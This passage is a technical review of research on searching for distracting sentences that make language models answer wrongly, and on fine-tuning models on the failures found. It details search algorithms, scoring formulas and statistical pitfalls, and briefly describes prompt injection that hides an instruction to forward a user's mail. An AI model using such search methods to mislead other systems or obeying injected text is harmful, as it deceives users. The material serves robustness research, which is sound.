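# Searching for distracting inputs with model feedback and training language models on the failures

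## Distracting inputs and the idea of training on them

A large language model can answer a question correctly and then get the same question wrong when a few plausible but irrelevant sentences are added. Several research groups now use this weakness to generate training data. They run a program that tries many additions to a question and keeps the ones that make a model fail. They then fine-tune on these failures, hoping the model will learn to ignore such text.

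Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Focus*, built a program of this kind. In one example from their results, the question is "Where does it never ever stop raining?" and the ten choices include Hawaii, England, Seattle and the rainforests. The correct choice is that no place has rain all the time. The program added two sentences after the question. One says that an unnamed city's overcast skies lead visitors to overestimate its rainfall, and the other says that many tropical regions owe their lush landscapes to frequent rain. Neither sentence describes rain that never stops. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, worked through the choices and picked England. After Huang and colleagues fine-tuned it on examples like this, it chose correctly, although partway through its reasoning it had dismissed the correct choice as "not an option".

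The paper does not include Gemma-2-2B's answer to the question without the added sentences, so the rain example alone cannot prove that they caused the mistake. It does include both answers for another example, which used Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. When asked which of alcohol, electricity, car engines and Stonehenge is made of minerals, the model chose Stonehenge. The program then added a remark about complex machines relying on minerals before the question and one about fermentation after it. The model switched to car engines and cited the machines as its reason.

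### What counts as a distraction

A distraction is text added to an input that should not change the right answer but may change the model's answer. People who build test sets tend to treat these as two separate requirements. In *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026), a clause added to an arithmetic problem must not affect the computation and must be plausible enough to distract. *SUPERNOVA* (2026), which adds distractions to reinforcement learning data, lists five rules for the model that writes them and marks as critical only the rule that the right answer must not change.

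A distraction must be plausible, which rules out meaningless noise such as the strings of junk characters that some attacks append to a prompt. It also contains no instructions, as in the sentences about rain. This distinguishes it from a prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction, such as one to forward the user's mail, inside a web page or other text that the model was only supposed to read, and the model fails by obeying the wrong party.

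False evidence is harder to separate from distraction, partly because the literature often uses the same word for both. *CaliDist* (2026) uses "assertion-style distractors", which attribute a wrong answer to a teacher, a textbook or Wikipedia. *Contextual Drag* (2026) places incorrect draft solutions before a problem and finds consistent drops in accuracy across current reasoning models. These are real weaknesses, but this kind of text is relevant to the question. A person with some reason to trust the textbook might also change their answer, and it isn't obvious that doing so would be wrong.

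Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, make these distinctions with small examples. They put different texts in front of the unfinished sentence "The capital of Germany is" and measure how much each text changes the model's raw score for "Berlin", which the model later converts into a probability.

| Kind of context | Text in front of the sentence | Change in the score of "Berlin" |
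|---|---|---|
| States the answer | "Germany's capital city is Berlin." | +4.8 |
| States a false answer | "The capital of Germany is Munich." | −2.6 |
| Same relation, other country | "The capital of France is Paris." | +1.8 |
| Irrelevant, short | "Computers are useful." | −1.1 |
| Irrelevant, longer | a sentence about computers performing simulations | −2.3 |
| Random word | "Calculator." | −0.2 |

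For this query, an irrelevant sentence about computers does nearly as much harm as a false one about Germany, while a random word does almost none. The sentence about Paris helps, presumably because it demonstrates the task. Text that doesn't change the right answer can therefore help or harm a model's performance, and finding out which requires measurement.

Mined distractions, meaning those that a search kept because they make a model fail, are hard to place in this scheme because they are on topic and favor a wrong answer. Huang and colleagues give the model that writes their distractions one of the wrong options and ask for a sentence that makes it seem reasonable but "should not contradict the correct answer". Such a sentence is close to false evidence, and some of the results seem to be false evidence. One question is about how drinking coffee affects growth. The right answer is that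 it "does not affect your growth", and the added text mentions studies in which heavy caffeine use in adolescence may interfere with bone density and so with growth. That is evidence on the question, whatever its quality. Another question is "Are all stars stars?", and the added text explains that brown dwarfs shine somewhat like stars but are not true stars. OpenAI's o1-mini answered yes to the question alone and no when the text was added. It is debatable whether the model lost track of the question or took the added text as a hint that the question was about classification.

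### Adversarial training

Training a model on deliberately hard inputs is an older idea, best known from image recognition. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted every pixel in images of handwritten digits by a fixed amount, in whichever direction raised the classifier's error. Their network misread 89.4% of the altered digits. They then trained a network on both ordinary and altered digits, updating the alterations to target the network as it learned, and the error on altered digits fell to 17.9%.

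As a control, Goodfellow and colleagues also trained networks on random pixel changes of the same size. These networks still misread 86.2% or 90.4% of the adversarial digits, depending on the kind of noise. Random changes mostly cancel out and rarely produce a hard input. They therefore described their method as a form of "hard example mining", because it trains on the few noisy inputs that are very hard to classify. The same reasoning supports searching for distractions instead of pasting in irrelevant sentences at random.

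Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the idea as a single optimization problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\,W(\theta, x, y)\,\big], \qquad W(\theta, x, y) = \max_{\delta\in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

$x$ is an input from the data $\mathcal{D}$, $y$ is its right answer, $\theta$ is the model's parameters, and the loss $L$ is large when the model does badly. $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of perturbations the attacker may use. In the inner maximum, $W$, the attacker looks for the allowed change $\delta$ that maximizes the current model's loss. The trainer then chooses parameters that minimize this worst-case loss, averaged over the data, which is the outer minimum.

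For images, the inner problem turned out to be manageable. $\mathcal{S}$ is a small box around the picture that limits how much each pixel can change, and the gradient of the loss shows which way to change every pixel at once. The standard method repeatedly takes a step in that direction and moves the picture back into the box if it has left. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of five test images. The final losses clustered tightly with no outliers, which suggests that gradient methods would not find a much worse perturbation. Against the strongest attacks they tried, their best networks kept more than 89% accuracy on handwritten digits and 46% on the small photographs in the CIFAR10 data set.

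A low value of the whole expression would guarantee robustness, but only to perturbations in $\mathcal{S}$, and only if the inner search comes close to the true maximum. If the search is weak, the value can be low even when the model is not robust. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) showed that a one-step attack from a random starting point trains image classifiers about as well as a repeated attack, with much less computation. It also described "catastrophic overfitting", in which a network becomes robust to the one-step attack but loses its robustness to stronger ones. A language model trained on distractions could fail similarly, improving only on the kinds of sentences that one particular generator tends to write.

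### From pixels to sentences

The formula applies to distractions if $\delta$ is a piece of added text and $\mathcal{S}$ contains every text that doesn't change the right answer. The outer problem is still ordinary training, but the inner one becomes much harder.

Text is discrete. A pixel can be made slightly brighter, but no word lies a small step from "rain" in the direction of higher loss, so following the gradient does not produce a sentence. With many commercial models, outsiders see only the answers and have no gradient to use. There are also too many candidates to try one by one, since a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces gives about $10^{94}$ strings of length twenty, nearly all of them gibberish.

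The worst difficulty is defining $\mathcal{S}$. For images, limiting how much each pixel can change is a reasonable guarantee that a 3 is still a 3. Limiting the length of added text gives no such guarantee, because a single "not" can reverse the right answer and a hundred words about the weather can leave it unchanged. A person or another model therefore has to judge whether each candidate preserves the answer, and will sometimes be wrong. Maximization makes these mistakes worse than their overall rate suggests. If an addition changes the right answer and the judge misses it, the target model is marked wrong for giving the new right answer, so the addition scores highly as a distraction.

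In practice, then, researchers settle for additions that are bad enough instead of finding the true maximum. They start with questions that have known answers and a target model, the model whose failures they want to find (many papers call it the "victim model"). A generator, which is also a language model and may be the same one, writes candidate distractions. For each candidate, the researchers sample several answers from the target model and compute its success rate, the share that are correct. This model feedback steers the search, because candidates that lower the success rate get priority for further additions. A separate check removes candidates that change the right answer, and the rest become training data. After training, the researchers test the model with and without distractions, since a gain in robustness is worth less if clean accuracy, the accuracy on the original inputs,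 has dropped. The trained model will have different weak spots, so the search can start again. Huang and colleagues went through this sequence once, while *Seirênes* (2026) repeats it as part of training, as self-play with evolving distractions.

There are three common ways to do the training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate good responses, which here are correct solutions to distracted questions. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on preference pairs, each consisting of one input with a preferred response and a rejected one. It makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one, without a separate reward model. The search already provides the rejected responses, because they are the failures it found. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs no written responses. The model makes its own attempts, a checker compares each final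 answer with the known one, and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

### Irrelevant sentences in arithmetic, and later findings

Jia and Liang used distracting sentences against reading-comprehension systems in 2017. For large language models, the usual starting point is *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* by Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023). They deliberately chose 100 easy grade-school arithmetic problems that at least one of their prompting methods could solve, and inserted one irrelevant sentence into each. One problem asks for Jessica's age, given that she is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years. The inserted sentence says that Claire's father was three times Jessica's age twenty years ago, which doesn't change the answer of 24. They varied the topic, names and numbers in their templates and checked by hand that the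 solutions stayed the same. The resulting benchmark, GSM-IC, contains 58,052 problems.

The main model tested, OpenAI's Codex, solved 95% of the original problems when prompted to reason step by step, and 72.4% of a sample of the altered ones. With the basic prompts and one answer per problem, no method solved more than 18% of the original problems under every insertion tried. On-topic sentences did more harm than off-topic ones (63.1% against 80.7% correct with the step-by-step prompt). Telling the model to feel free to ignore irrelevant information raised the 72.4% to 77.8%. When twenty answers were sampled per problem, at least one was right for 99.7% of the altered problems. This is perhaps the most useful result for anyone planning to train on failures, because sampling could supply both a good response and a bad one to the same input.

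Distraction also affects models much newer than Codex. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) build problems from a graph of quantities and add distractions only off the path to the solution. This guarantees that the correct answer stays the same, but the resulting prose is very stilted. On five-step problems, the share of GPT-4.1's solutions with every step correct fell from 26% with one distraction to 2% with fifteen. Final answers, a less strict measure, held up better. They also trained a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, on several versions of the data and tested it on problems with distractions. It solved 35.9% after training on clean problems, 64.8% after training with light distractions and 78.0% after training with heavy ones. Training with heavy distractions did not reduce accuracy on clean problems, while training with light ones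 reduced it by almost fifteen points. These results fit the idea of training on hard examples, but they come from one model with a billion parameters, and the harder examples had more distractions rather than ones found by search.

Other work examines how distracting text affects a model's responses and internal workings. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that models produce shorter reasoning when irrelevant text surrounds a self-contained problem, even when that text is recognizably Shakespeare. Kukreja and colleagues trace part of the accuracy loss to attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another, and find about ten responsible heads per model. Blocking those heads from using the added text recovered 57% of the lost accuracy on average, without any training.

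*Adaptive Distraction* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the version of *Breaking Focus* published at NeurIPS, gives a further reason to search. It argues that distractions from fixed templates or retrieval have limited effect on contemporary models, so the target model's own behaviour should guide how distractions are written. The premise is a little too strong, since *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) cut Gemini-2.5-Pro's average score by 38.3% with question-specific distractions that no search had tuned to that model. But random documents lowered the same model's score by only 9.0%, so the choice of text clearly matters.

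## What the model's own answers tell the search

A search for distractions needs a way to determine which of two candidate texts harms the target model more. There are several ways to measure this, and the choice affects what the search finds and how trustworthy the result is.

### Counting correct answers

The most direct measurement is the success rate. Huang and colleagues give each candidate to the target model $n$ times, count the $k$ correct answers, and compute $\hat{p} = k/n$. This requires only the answers, so it works on commercial models such as GPT-4o, one of their targets. It also measures what people usually care about, which is whether the final answer is right after any reasoning.

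The search samples $n = 5$ answers for each candidate and counts the candidate as successful only if all five are wrong. Five answers give only a rough estimate of the model's true success rate $p$ on an input. The standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, or about 22 percentage points when $p$ is 50%. The chance that all five answers are wrong is $(1-p)^5$, so an input that the model answers correctly 30% of the time still has about a 17% chance ($0.7^5$) of producing no correct answers.

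| True success rate | All 5 answers wrong | All 20 answers wrong | At least one of 20 such candidates gets 5 wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59% | 12% | over 99.9% |
| 20% | 33% | 1.2% | over 99.9% |
| 30% | 17% | 0.08% | 97% |
| 50% | 3% | 0.0001% | 47% |
| 70% | 0.2% | practically never | 5% |

The last column matters most for a search. Suppose a model still answers a question correctly half the time, no matter which sentence the generator adds. Each candidate then has only a 3% chance of looking like a complete success, but the chance that at least one of twenty does is almost 50%.

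These figures assume that the answers are independent, so the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, has to be high enough. Near zero, the model gives almost the same answer every time, and five answers carry little more information than one.

### Lucky failures

A search that keeps only complete failures will thus keep some inputs on which the model was merely unlucky. When someone samples new answers to the kept inputs, the luck doesn't repeat and accuracy rises. The size of the rise depends on how hard the candidates were to begin with. If their true success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the average true rate among those with no correct answers in $n$ tries would be

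$$\frac{\int_0^1 p\,(1-p)^n\,dp}{\int_0^1 (1-p)^n\,dp} = \frac{1}{n+2}$$

This is 14% for five answers and 4.5% for twenty. The figure would be higher if most candidates were weak distractions, which seems likely early in a search.

In their largest run, Huang and colleagues targeted GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and their algorithm kept only inputs that the model never answered correctly. When they later tested GPT-4o-mini on these inputs, it scored between roughly 16% and 25.5%, depending on the source of the questions. Luck may not explain all of these correct answers, because they ran the later test at a temperature near zero, which could change some answers by itself.

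The same effect weakens one of their conclusions. GPT-4o-mini scored 18.5% on distractions from a search in which it was both generator and target, and 23.5% on distractions from a search in which GPT-4o had both roles. They infer that a model "is more aware of its weaknesses" than other models are. But GPT-4o-mini had already failed the inputs in the first set, whereas GPT-4o had failed those in the second. GPT-4o-mini should therefore do worse on the first set even without any awareness of its own weaknesses.

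Scores from models that were not used in the selection are easier to interpret. On the distractions found with GPT-4o-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 87.3% to 34.5% on everyday-knowledge questions (CommonsenseQA) and from 87.7% to 64.5% on academic ones (MMLU). The search did not use Claude's answers, so bad luck in those answers cannot have inflated the drops. Some of the fall may still come from the choice of questions, because a search probably succeeds more often on questions that are already hard for models.

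Benchmark builders face the same problem. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) excluded any submitted question that leading models could answer, so a low score for one of the models used for filtering is partly due to the filtering.

In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) measured this effect in systems that rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scores better on a small set of tasks. These systems select for high scores, so luck biased their results upward. With 16 tasks in the selection set, the final score exceeded accuracy on held-out tasks by 13 to 20 points. With 256 tasks, the excess was 1 to 5 points. Part of the excess comes from the number of candidates. The best of four equally good candidates with independent errors scores about one standard deviation above their average, and the best of sixteen about 1.8. In the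 tests with 16 tasks, only 1% to 51% of the winning rewrite's measured advantage over its rivals remained on other tasks.

Scoring the starting and final instructions on 64 tasks not used in selection removed the average bias, although single estimates were still off by about six points. The equivalent for distractions is to draw new answers to every kept input and report only those. It is less clear whether this would also produce better training data. Hu and Tang tried several stricter rules for accepting a rewrite, and none beat the simple rule over whole runs. An input that the model gets right 30% of the time may also still be useful for training, since it supplies both right and wrong answers. The main danger of lucky failures is that they exaggerate how vulnerable the model was.

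### Subtracting the model's ordinary failures

A success rate of zero also doesn't show that the added text caused the errors, because the model may not know the answer even without that text. Huang and colleagues' algorithm immediately adds a question to its list of successes if the model gets it wrong five times before any distraction is added.

The remedy is to sample answers to the original question too and take the difference:

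$$\hat{\Delta}(q,h) = \hat{p}(q) - \hat{p}(q,h)$$

Here $\hat{p}(q)$ is the success rate on question $q$ alone and $\hat{p}(q,h)$ is the rate with distraction $h$ added. *Seirênes* uses the difference $\hat{p}(q) - \hat{p}(q,h)$ to reward the generator in self-play and estimates each rate from eight answers. The difference cannot exceed the clean success rate $\hat{p}(q)$. If the model solves a question once in eight attempts, a distraction can score at most 12.5 percentage points, so the search gets little reward for attacking questions the model rarely solves.

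The difference requires no more access to the model than the success rate does, but it includes noise from two samples. If the model solves a question half the time and a distraction has no effect, the distraction will still appear to lower the success rate by 25 points or more about 23% of the time when the model answers eight times with it and eight times without. If all candidates for a question share one clean sample, an error in that sample shifts their scores equally. This leaves their ranking unchanged, but a clean sample with an unusually high success rate can make all of them look harmful.

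### Reading probabilities

Someone who can run the target model directly can read the probabilities it assigns to possible next words instead of sampling answers. For a one-word answer such as "Berlin", a single pass through the model gives the exact probability. Comparing that probability with and without a distraction reveals changes too small to appear in five sampled answers.

This works less well when the model reasons before it answers. The probability of answer $a$ to input $x$ is then a sum over every line of reasoning $z$ the model might produce:

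$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_{z} p(z \mid x)\, p(a \mid x, z)$$

The sum has far too many terms to compute in full, so in practice one has to sample some lines of reasoning, which makes the result noisy again.

Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measure a different probability. They study retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up passages in a document collection and places them in the prompt for the model to use. To score an irrelevant passage $d$ for a question $q$, they tell the model to answer from the passage alone and to output NO-RESPONSE if the passage doesn't contain the answer. The score is the probability that the model fails to abstain:

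$$\mathrm{DE}_q(d) = 1 - p(\text{NO-RESPONSE} \mid q, d)$$

They write NO-RESPONSE into the prompt where the answer would go, run the model over the text once, and read the probability of the first token of NO-RESPONSE. The model doesn't have to generate anything, so this takes much less computation than sampling several worked answers.

The score does not distinguish a wrong answer from a correct one that the model learned in training. Amiraz and colleagues reply that they only rank passages for the same question, so a tendency to answer from memory should affect all of them similarly. That is a fair defence of the ranking, but they later label passages as hard or weak using fixed cut-offs across all questions. The score also depends on the model following the instruction. Falcon-3-3B, a small open model, often failed to follow it, so almost every passage looked highly distracting.

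| Measurement | Formula | Access needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | share correct of $n$ answers | answers only | noisy at small $n$; counts questions the model never knew |
| Clean minus distracted success | $\hat{p}(q) - \hat{p}(q,h)$ | answers only, with and without the distraction | noise from two samples |
| Probability of the right answer | $p(a \mid x)$ | word probabilities | no exact value once the model reasons first |
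| Probability of not abstaining | $1 - p(\text{NO-RESPONSE} \mid q,d)$ | word probabilities | counts right answers from memory as distraction |

For a closed model, one possible workaround is to score candidates on an open model and hope the ranking carries over. Amiraz and colleagues compared scores from seven open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The rank correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.47 to 0.76, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They conclude that the distracting effect depends much more on the passage than on the model, which seems too strong for correlations of this size. One of their passages scored 1.00 on Falcon-3-3B and 0.04 on Llama-3.3-70B.

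### Collecting hard passages

That passage belongs to the question of which movie has the song "On the Road Again", and the right answer is *Honeysuckle Rose*. The passage says that many people believe the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*, and it twice calls this a misconception. Falcon-3-3B answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*, although the prompt also contained a passage with the right answer.

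Amiraz and colleagues gathered candidates like this from eight sources. Four are retrieval methods that search Wikipedia. A standard retriever turns questions and passages into vectors and returns the passages closest to the question. A second retriever subtracts the vector of the right answer from that of the question, in order to find passages that are on topic but far from the answer. They used each retriever with and without a reranker, a second model that reorders the top twenty results. For the other four sources, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote passages of a given type:

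- a related topic, such as the birth date of Abraham Lincoln's son when the question is about Lincoln's own
- a hypothetical or historical situation in which the answer would be different
- a wrong answer that the passage itself denies
- a wrong answer that the passage presents as uncertain

They discarded passages that contained or implied the known answer, then scored the rest. On Llama-3.1-8B, the standard retriever with reranking supplied the most distracting passage for 52% of questions, counting ties, compared with 12% for related-topic passages. Reranking made the top irrelevant results more distracting, presumably because an irrelevant passage that a good retrieval system ranks highly also looks like an answer to the language model. Another source did better on the remaining 48%, which is a reason to pool several sources.

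The abstention score also predicts errors in a task where abstaining is not the goal. Researchers gave models a passage containing the answer and added one irrelevant passage. Irrelevant passages scoring below 0.2 lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 5.4 points, depending on the model, while those scoring above 0.8 lowered it by 5.9 to 11.5 points. The smallest drop in the high-scoring group was for Llama-3.3-70B, from 81.1% to 75.2%.

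### Fine-tuning on hard passages and on ordinary ones

Amiraz and colleagues then compared mined and unmined training data. They took 800 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and built three training sets with five passages per question. One used the top five results from the standard retriever, and another used the top five after reranking. In the third set, which was mined, half the examples had one relevant passage and the four most distracting ones, and the other half had five distracting passages and no relevant one. They trained Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B on each set with SFT. They tested the models on the remaining questions from Natural Questions and on three other question sets, each with a mixture of all three kinds of passages.

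For the 3B model, mined training gave the best overall accuracy on all four tests. The model scored 42.8% on Natural Questions, against 40.7% with the best alternative, 43.2% against 40.1% on PopQA, 74.5% against 67.8% on TriviaQA, and 49.7% against 42.1% on WebQuestions. The 8B model gained less from mined training, which led by 2.4 to 2.6 points on three tests and trailed reranked training by 0.8 points on PopQA, a difference that was not statistically significant.

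The results differ greatly between kinds of test passages, which these totals don't show. Each cell in the next table shows accuracy after training on ordinary retrieval results, then accuracy after training on mined passages.

| Test questions | 3B, ordinary passages | 3B, mined passages | 8B, ordinary passages | 8B, mined passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 50.4 → 46.7 | 31.3 → 39.2 | 54.9 → 51.8 | 39.1 → 47.6 |
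| PopQA | 47.4 → 46.2 | 30.4 → 38.5 | 54.1 → 52.4 | 42.3 → 46.7 |
| TriviaQA | 77.8 → 79.9 | 56.6 → 68.7 | 84.3 → 83.6 | 71.5 → 79.2 |
| WebQuestions | 45.7 → 49.6 | 37.7 → 48.9 | 51.1 → 50.7 | 44.4 → 51.1 |

Training on mined passages gives higher scores on mined passages in every case, by 4.4 to 12.1 points. With ordinary passages, it makes the 8B model slightly worse on all four tests, and the results with reranked passages are similar. The 8B model's overall lead therefore comes entirely from the mined part of the tests, which appears to have about half the weight in the published averages. If the three kinds of passages counted equally, its lead on Natural Questions would shrink from 2.4 points to about half a point. The 3B model supports the method better, because it also improved with ordinary passages on TriviaQA and WebQuestions, whose questions came from sources it had not seen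 in training.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the difficulty of the passages. Most of it appears when no passage contains the answer and the model has to rely on memory. In such cases on Natural Questions, the 8B model scored 32.0% after mined training and 21.0% after ordinary training. When a relevant passage was present, it scored 59.8% after mined training and 62.4% after ordinary training. Half of the mined training examples lacked a relevant passage, while judging by the test scores, only about a fifth of ordinary retrieval results for Natural Questions did. The mined set therefore gave the model far more practice at ignoring the passages altogether, and it might have learned the same habit from easy irrelevant passages. The comparison did not include a fourth training set with the same even split but unmined irrelevant passages, which would have separated the two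 explanations.

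## Tree search for distractions that change the model's answer

A tree search alternates between writing distractions and scoring them, whereas Amiraz and colleagues collected their passages first and scored them afterwards. The program writes a sentence, measures how much harm it does, and then adds more sentences to the most promising attempts. Huang and colleagues describe such a search in detail. In the published version of the same work, Wang and colleagues report an average performance drop of over 45%.

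### One step of the search

The search starts from a multiple-choice question with a known answer. For each wrong option, the generator writes one sentence that favors that option without openly mentioning it, so a four-choice question produces three new versions, each with a different sentence before or after the question.

The program discards a version if a language model judges that the sentence has changed the question's meaning, or if the version is more than ten times as long as the original. Huang and colleagues set the length limit because long inputs can lower accuracy by themselves, and they wanted to measure only the effect of distraction.

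The target model then answers each remaining version five times. If all five answers are wrong, the version goes on the list of mined distractions. Otherwise it joins a queue, and the program may later take it out and add another sentence in the same way. One step on a four-choice question takes up to three calls to the generator, three to the judge, and fifteen to the target to measure the harm.

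The paper's overview illustrates this with a question about how many people died from terrorism worldwide in 2017. The options are 260, 2,600, 26,000 and 260,000, and the correct answer is 26,000. The finished version adds two sentences, one about an earthquake that caused thousands of casualties and one about a drop in reported terrorist incidents in Southeast Asia. The model's answer changes to 2,600. Both sentences suggest a smaller number, though neither gives a death toll for terrorism.

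Another example adds three sentences to a question about when Ancestral Puebloan culture flourished. The right answer is "just after A.D. 1000". All three sentences are about the spread of early agriculture in the region, and the last mentions changes going back "several millennia". Gemma-2-27B, a larger model from the same family as the one that failed the rain question, answered the original question correctly. With the added sentences, it switched to "before A.D. 1000" and cited the millennia as its reason. "Several millennia" seems intended to support a different wrong option, "5,000 years ago", but the search records only whether the answer is right, not which wrong option the model chose.

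### Which version to extend next

The program always extends the version with the highest value in the queue. For a version $P'$ with success rate $r$, the value is

$$V(P') = \exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha}{r}\right)\cdot \text{depth}^{-\gamma}$$

where depth is the version's level in the tree. Huang and colleagues set $\alpha = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, so the value is $\exp(2/r)$ divided by the depth. With five answers per version, $r$ can take only five values above zero:

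| Correct answers out of 5 | Value at depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (r = 0.2) | 22,026 | 11,013 | 7,342 | 4,405 |
| 2 (r = 0.4) | 148 | 74 | 49 | 30 |
| 3 (r = 0.6) | 28 | 14 | 9.3 | 5.6 |
| 4 (r = 0.8) | 12 | 6.1 | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| 5 (r = 1) | 7.4 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

Success rate nearly always outweighs depth. Going from two correct answers to one multiplies the value by 148, so a version with one correct answer at depth 100 would still rank above one with two at depth 1. The depth penalty matters mainly among weak distractions. For example, a version with three correct answers at depth 3 (value 9.3) ranks below one with four at depth 1 (value 12).

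Such a steep formula puts a lot of weight on a noisy measurement. If two versions both have a true success rate of 40%, five answers each will give them different scores about 75% of the time, and the program will strongly favor one by chance. The harm is limited, because a bad ranking wastes calls but doesn't add anything to the list of mined distractions.

All the questions also share one queue. The program starts with questions that the target already gets wrong most of the time, then moves to those it answers reliably. If the search runs out of budget before the queue is empty, the mined set will contain too many questions that the target often got wrong even without distractions.

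### Ending a branch

Huang and colleagues use two rules to cut the search short. The first, "diversity control", stops one question from filling the list with similar versions. If more than three children of a version make the target fail every time, the program keeps the three with the highest values and abandons the branch. As printed, the rule never applies to a question with four choices, because it has only three children. The value formula also divides by the target's success rate, which is zero for all the children being ranked.

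The other rule, "performance-based pruning", drops versions that aren't making the question harder. If the target answers every child correctly all five times, the program doesn't pursue those children. It also drops a branch when the lowest success rate rises for several levels in a row, which suggests that the extra sentences are making the question easier. The first check is unlikely to drop a good branch through bad luck. If three children each have a true success rate of 80%, the target gets all fifteen answers right only 3.5% of the time.

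The length limit probably ends many branches too. The program added two twenty-word sentences to the five-word question "What is made of minerals?" This made it nine times as long as the original, leaving no room for a third sentence of that length.

This may explain why distractions for MMLU often took more steps to find. About 85% of successful distractions for CommonsenseQA and 80% for OpenbookQA, a set of elementary science questions, appeared within the first three levels, while almost 30% of those for MMLU needed five or more steps. Huang and colleagues conclude that specialized questions require more layered distractions. But nearly half of the altered MMLU questions stayed within three times their original length, while about 70% of the altered OpenbookQA questions grew to more than five times theirs. The original MMLU questions must therefore be longer, so the limit leaves room for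 more sentences.

### Why not Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play board games, also samples outcomes to decide which branch to explore. It balances following the branches that have done best so far against trying branches it has rarely visited. Huang and colleagues reject it because the number of wrong options already fixes the width of their tree, which they say makes this balance unnecessary. They also want to avoid the extra computation.

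The first reason is not very convincing. The number of wrong options determines how many sentences to write at each step, but the program still has to choose which version to extend. With only five answers per version, some good candidates will look bad by chance, and a method that occasionally returned to them would recover a few. The better reason is that most successful searches are shallow, which leaves little for a more careful method to improve.

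A tree with one child per wrong option also requires a list of wrong options. *Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?* (2026) adapts feedback-guided search to agents that operate a computer by looking at screenshots, where there is no such list. At each depth, a language model independently proposes several sets of extra interface elements to place on the screen. The search stops as soon as an agent clicks outside the correct element. If every set fails, the search picks the most promising one and adds more elements to it. The same approach could work for open-ended questions, with several independently written sentences instead of one per wrong option.

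### How far accuracy fell

For their largest experiment, Huang and colleagues took 300 questions from each of four benchmarks: CommonsenseQA, OpenbookQA, MMLU and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. GPT-4o-mini both generated the distractions and served as the target model. The researchers then gave the mined questions to seven models and prompted them to think step by step. Each cell shows accuracy in percent on the original questions, then on the mined ones.

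| Model | CommonsenseQA | OpenbookQA | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (the target) | 85.7 → 22.0 | 89.7 → 22.8 | 60.7 → 16.0 | 78.7 → 25.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.3 → 23.0 | 80.7 → 21.2 | 57.0 → 28.3 | 69.7 → 30.0 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 85.7 → 24.9 | 86.7 → 23.1 | 78.2 → 44.9 | 75.3 → 34.0 |
| o1-mini | 85.6 → 29.6 | 89.7 → 37.7 | 74.8 → 52.3 | 80.3 → 45.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 88.0 → 30.4 | 91.7 → 32.5 | 79.0 → 44.2 | 80.7 → 41.2 |
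| GPT-4o | 89.0 → 27.7 | 95.0 → 37.5 | 75.7 → 49.4 | 87.0 → 55.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.3 → 34.5 | 95.3 → 52.9 | 84.0 → 73.4 | 87.7 → 64.5 |

The average drop across the table is 45.4 percentage points. Leaving out GPT-4o-mini's row, which has the selection bias, only reduces it to 43.4 points. On OpenbookQA, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-27B scored slightly below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The added sentences seem to have steered these models to particular wrong answers, because mere confusion should have left their scores at or above the guessing rate.

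The other six models lost 57 points on CommonsenseQA and 56 on OpenbookQA, but 35 on MMLU and 26 on TruthfulQA. Huang and colleagues suggest that models are more vulnerable to distractions on tasks that require domain knowledge. These results don't fit that explanation well, since MMLU requires the most specialized knowledge and CommonsenseQA the least.

A simpler explanation is that everyday questions often have several defensible answers. In one question about what could happen if James decides to compete, the options include "might win", "lose" and "enemies", and the right answer is "might win". After the program added two sentences about competition turning acquaintances into rivals, GPT-4o-mini chose "enemies", an answer many people would accept. The people who checked the mined questions also found changed answers most often on CommonsenseQA and OpenbookQA.

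The drops probably overstate the effect of the distractions. The original scores appear to cover all 300 questions from each benchmark, while the distracted scores cover only the questions that ended up on the list. In a later test on a sample of the same questions, the search succeeded on just 56%. A question that GPT-4o-mini answered correctly under every distraction doesn't lower the drop, because it is missing from the distracted score.

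The second reason is that the printed algorithm adds a question straight to the list if the target fails it without any distraction. GPT-4o-mini got about 21% of the original questions wrong. If all of these went on the list, they would make up more than a third of the questions that the search counted as successes. They would be a smaller share of the mined inputs, because when distractions do make the target fail a question, the search usually yields several versions of it. The paper doesn't mention removing these questions before testing the models, which would be easy to do.

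### What the search adds to a single prompt

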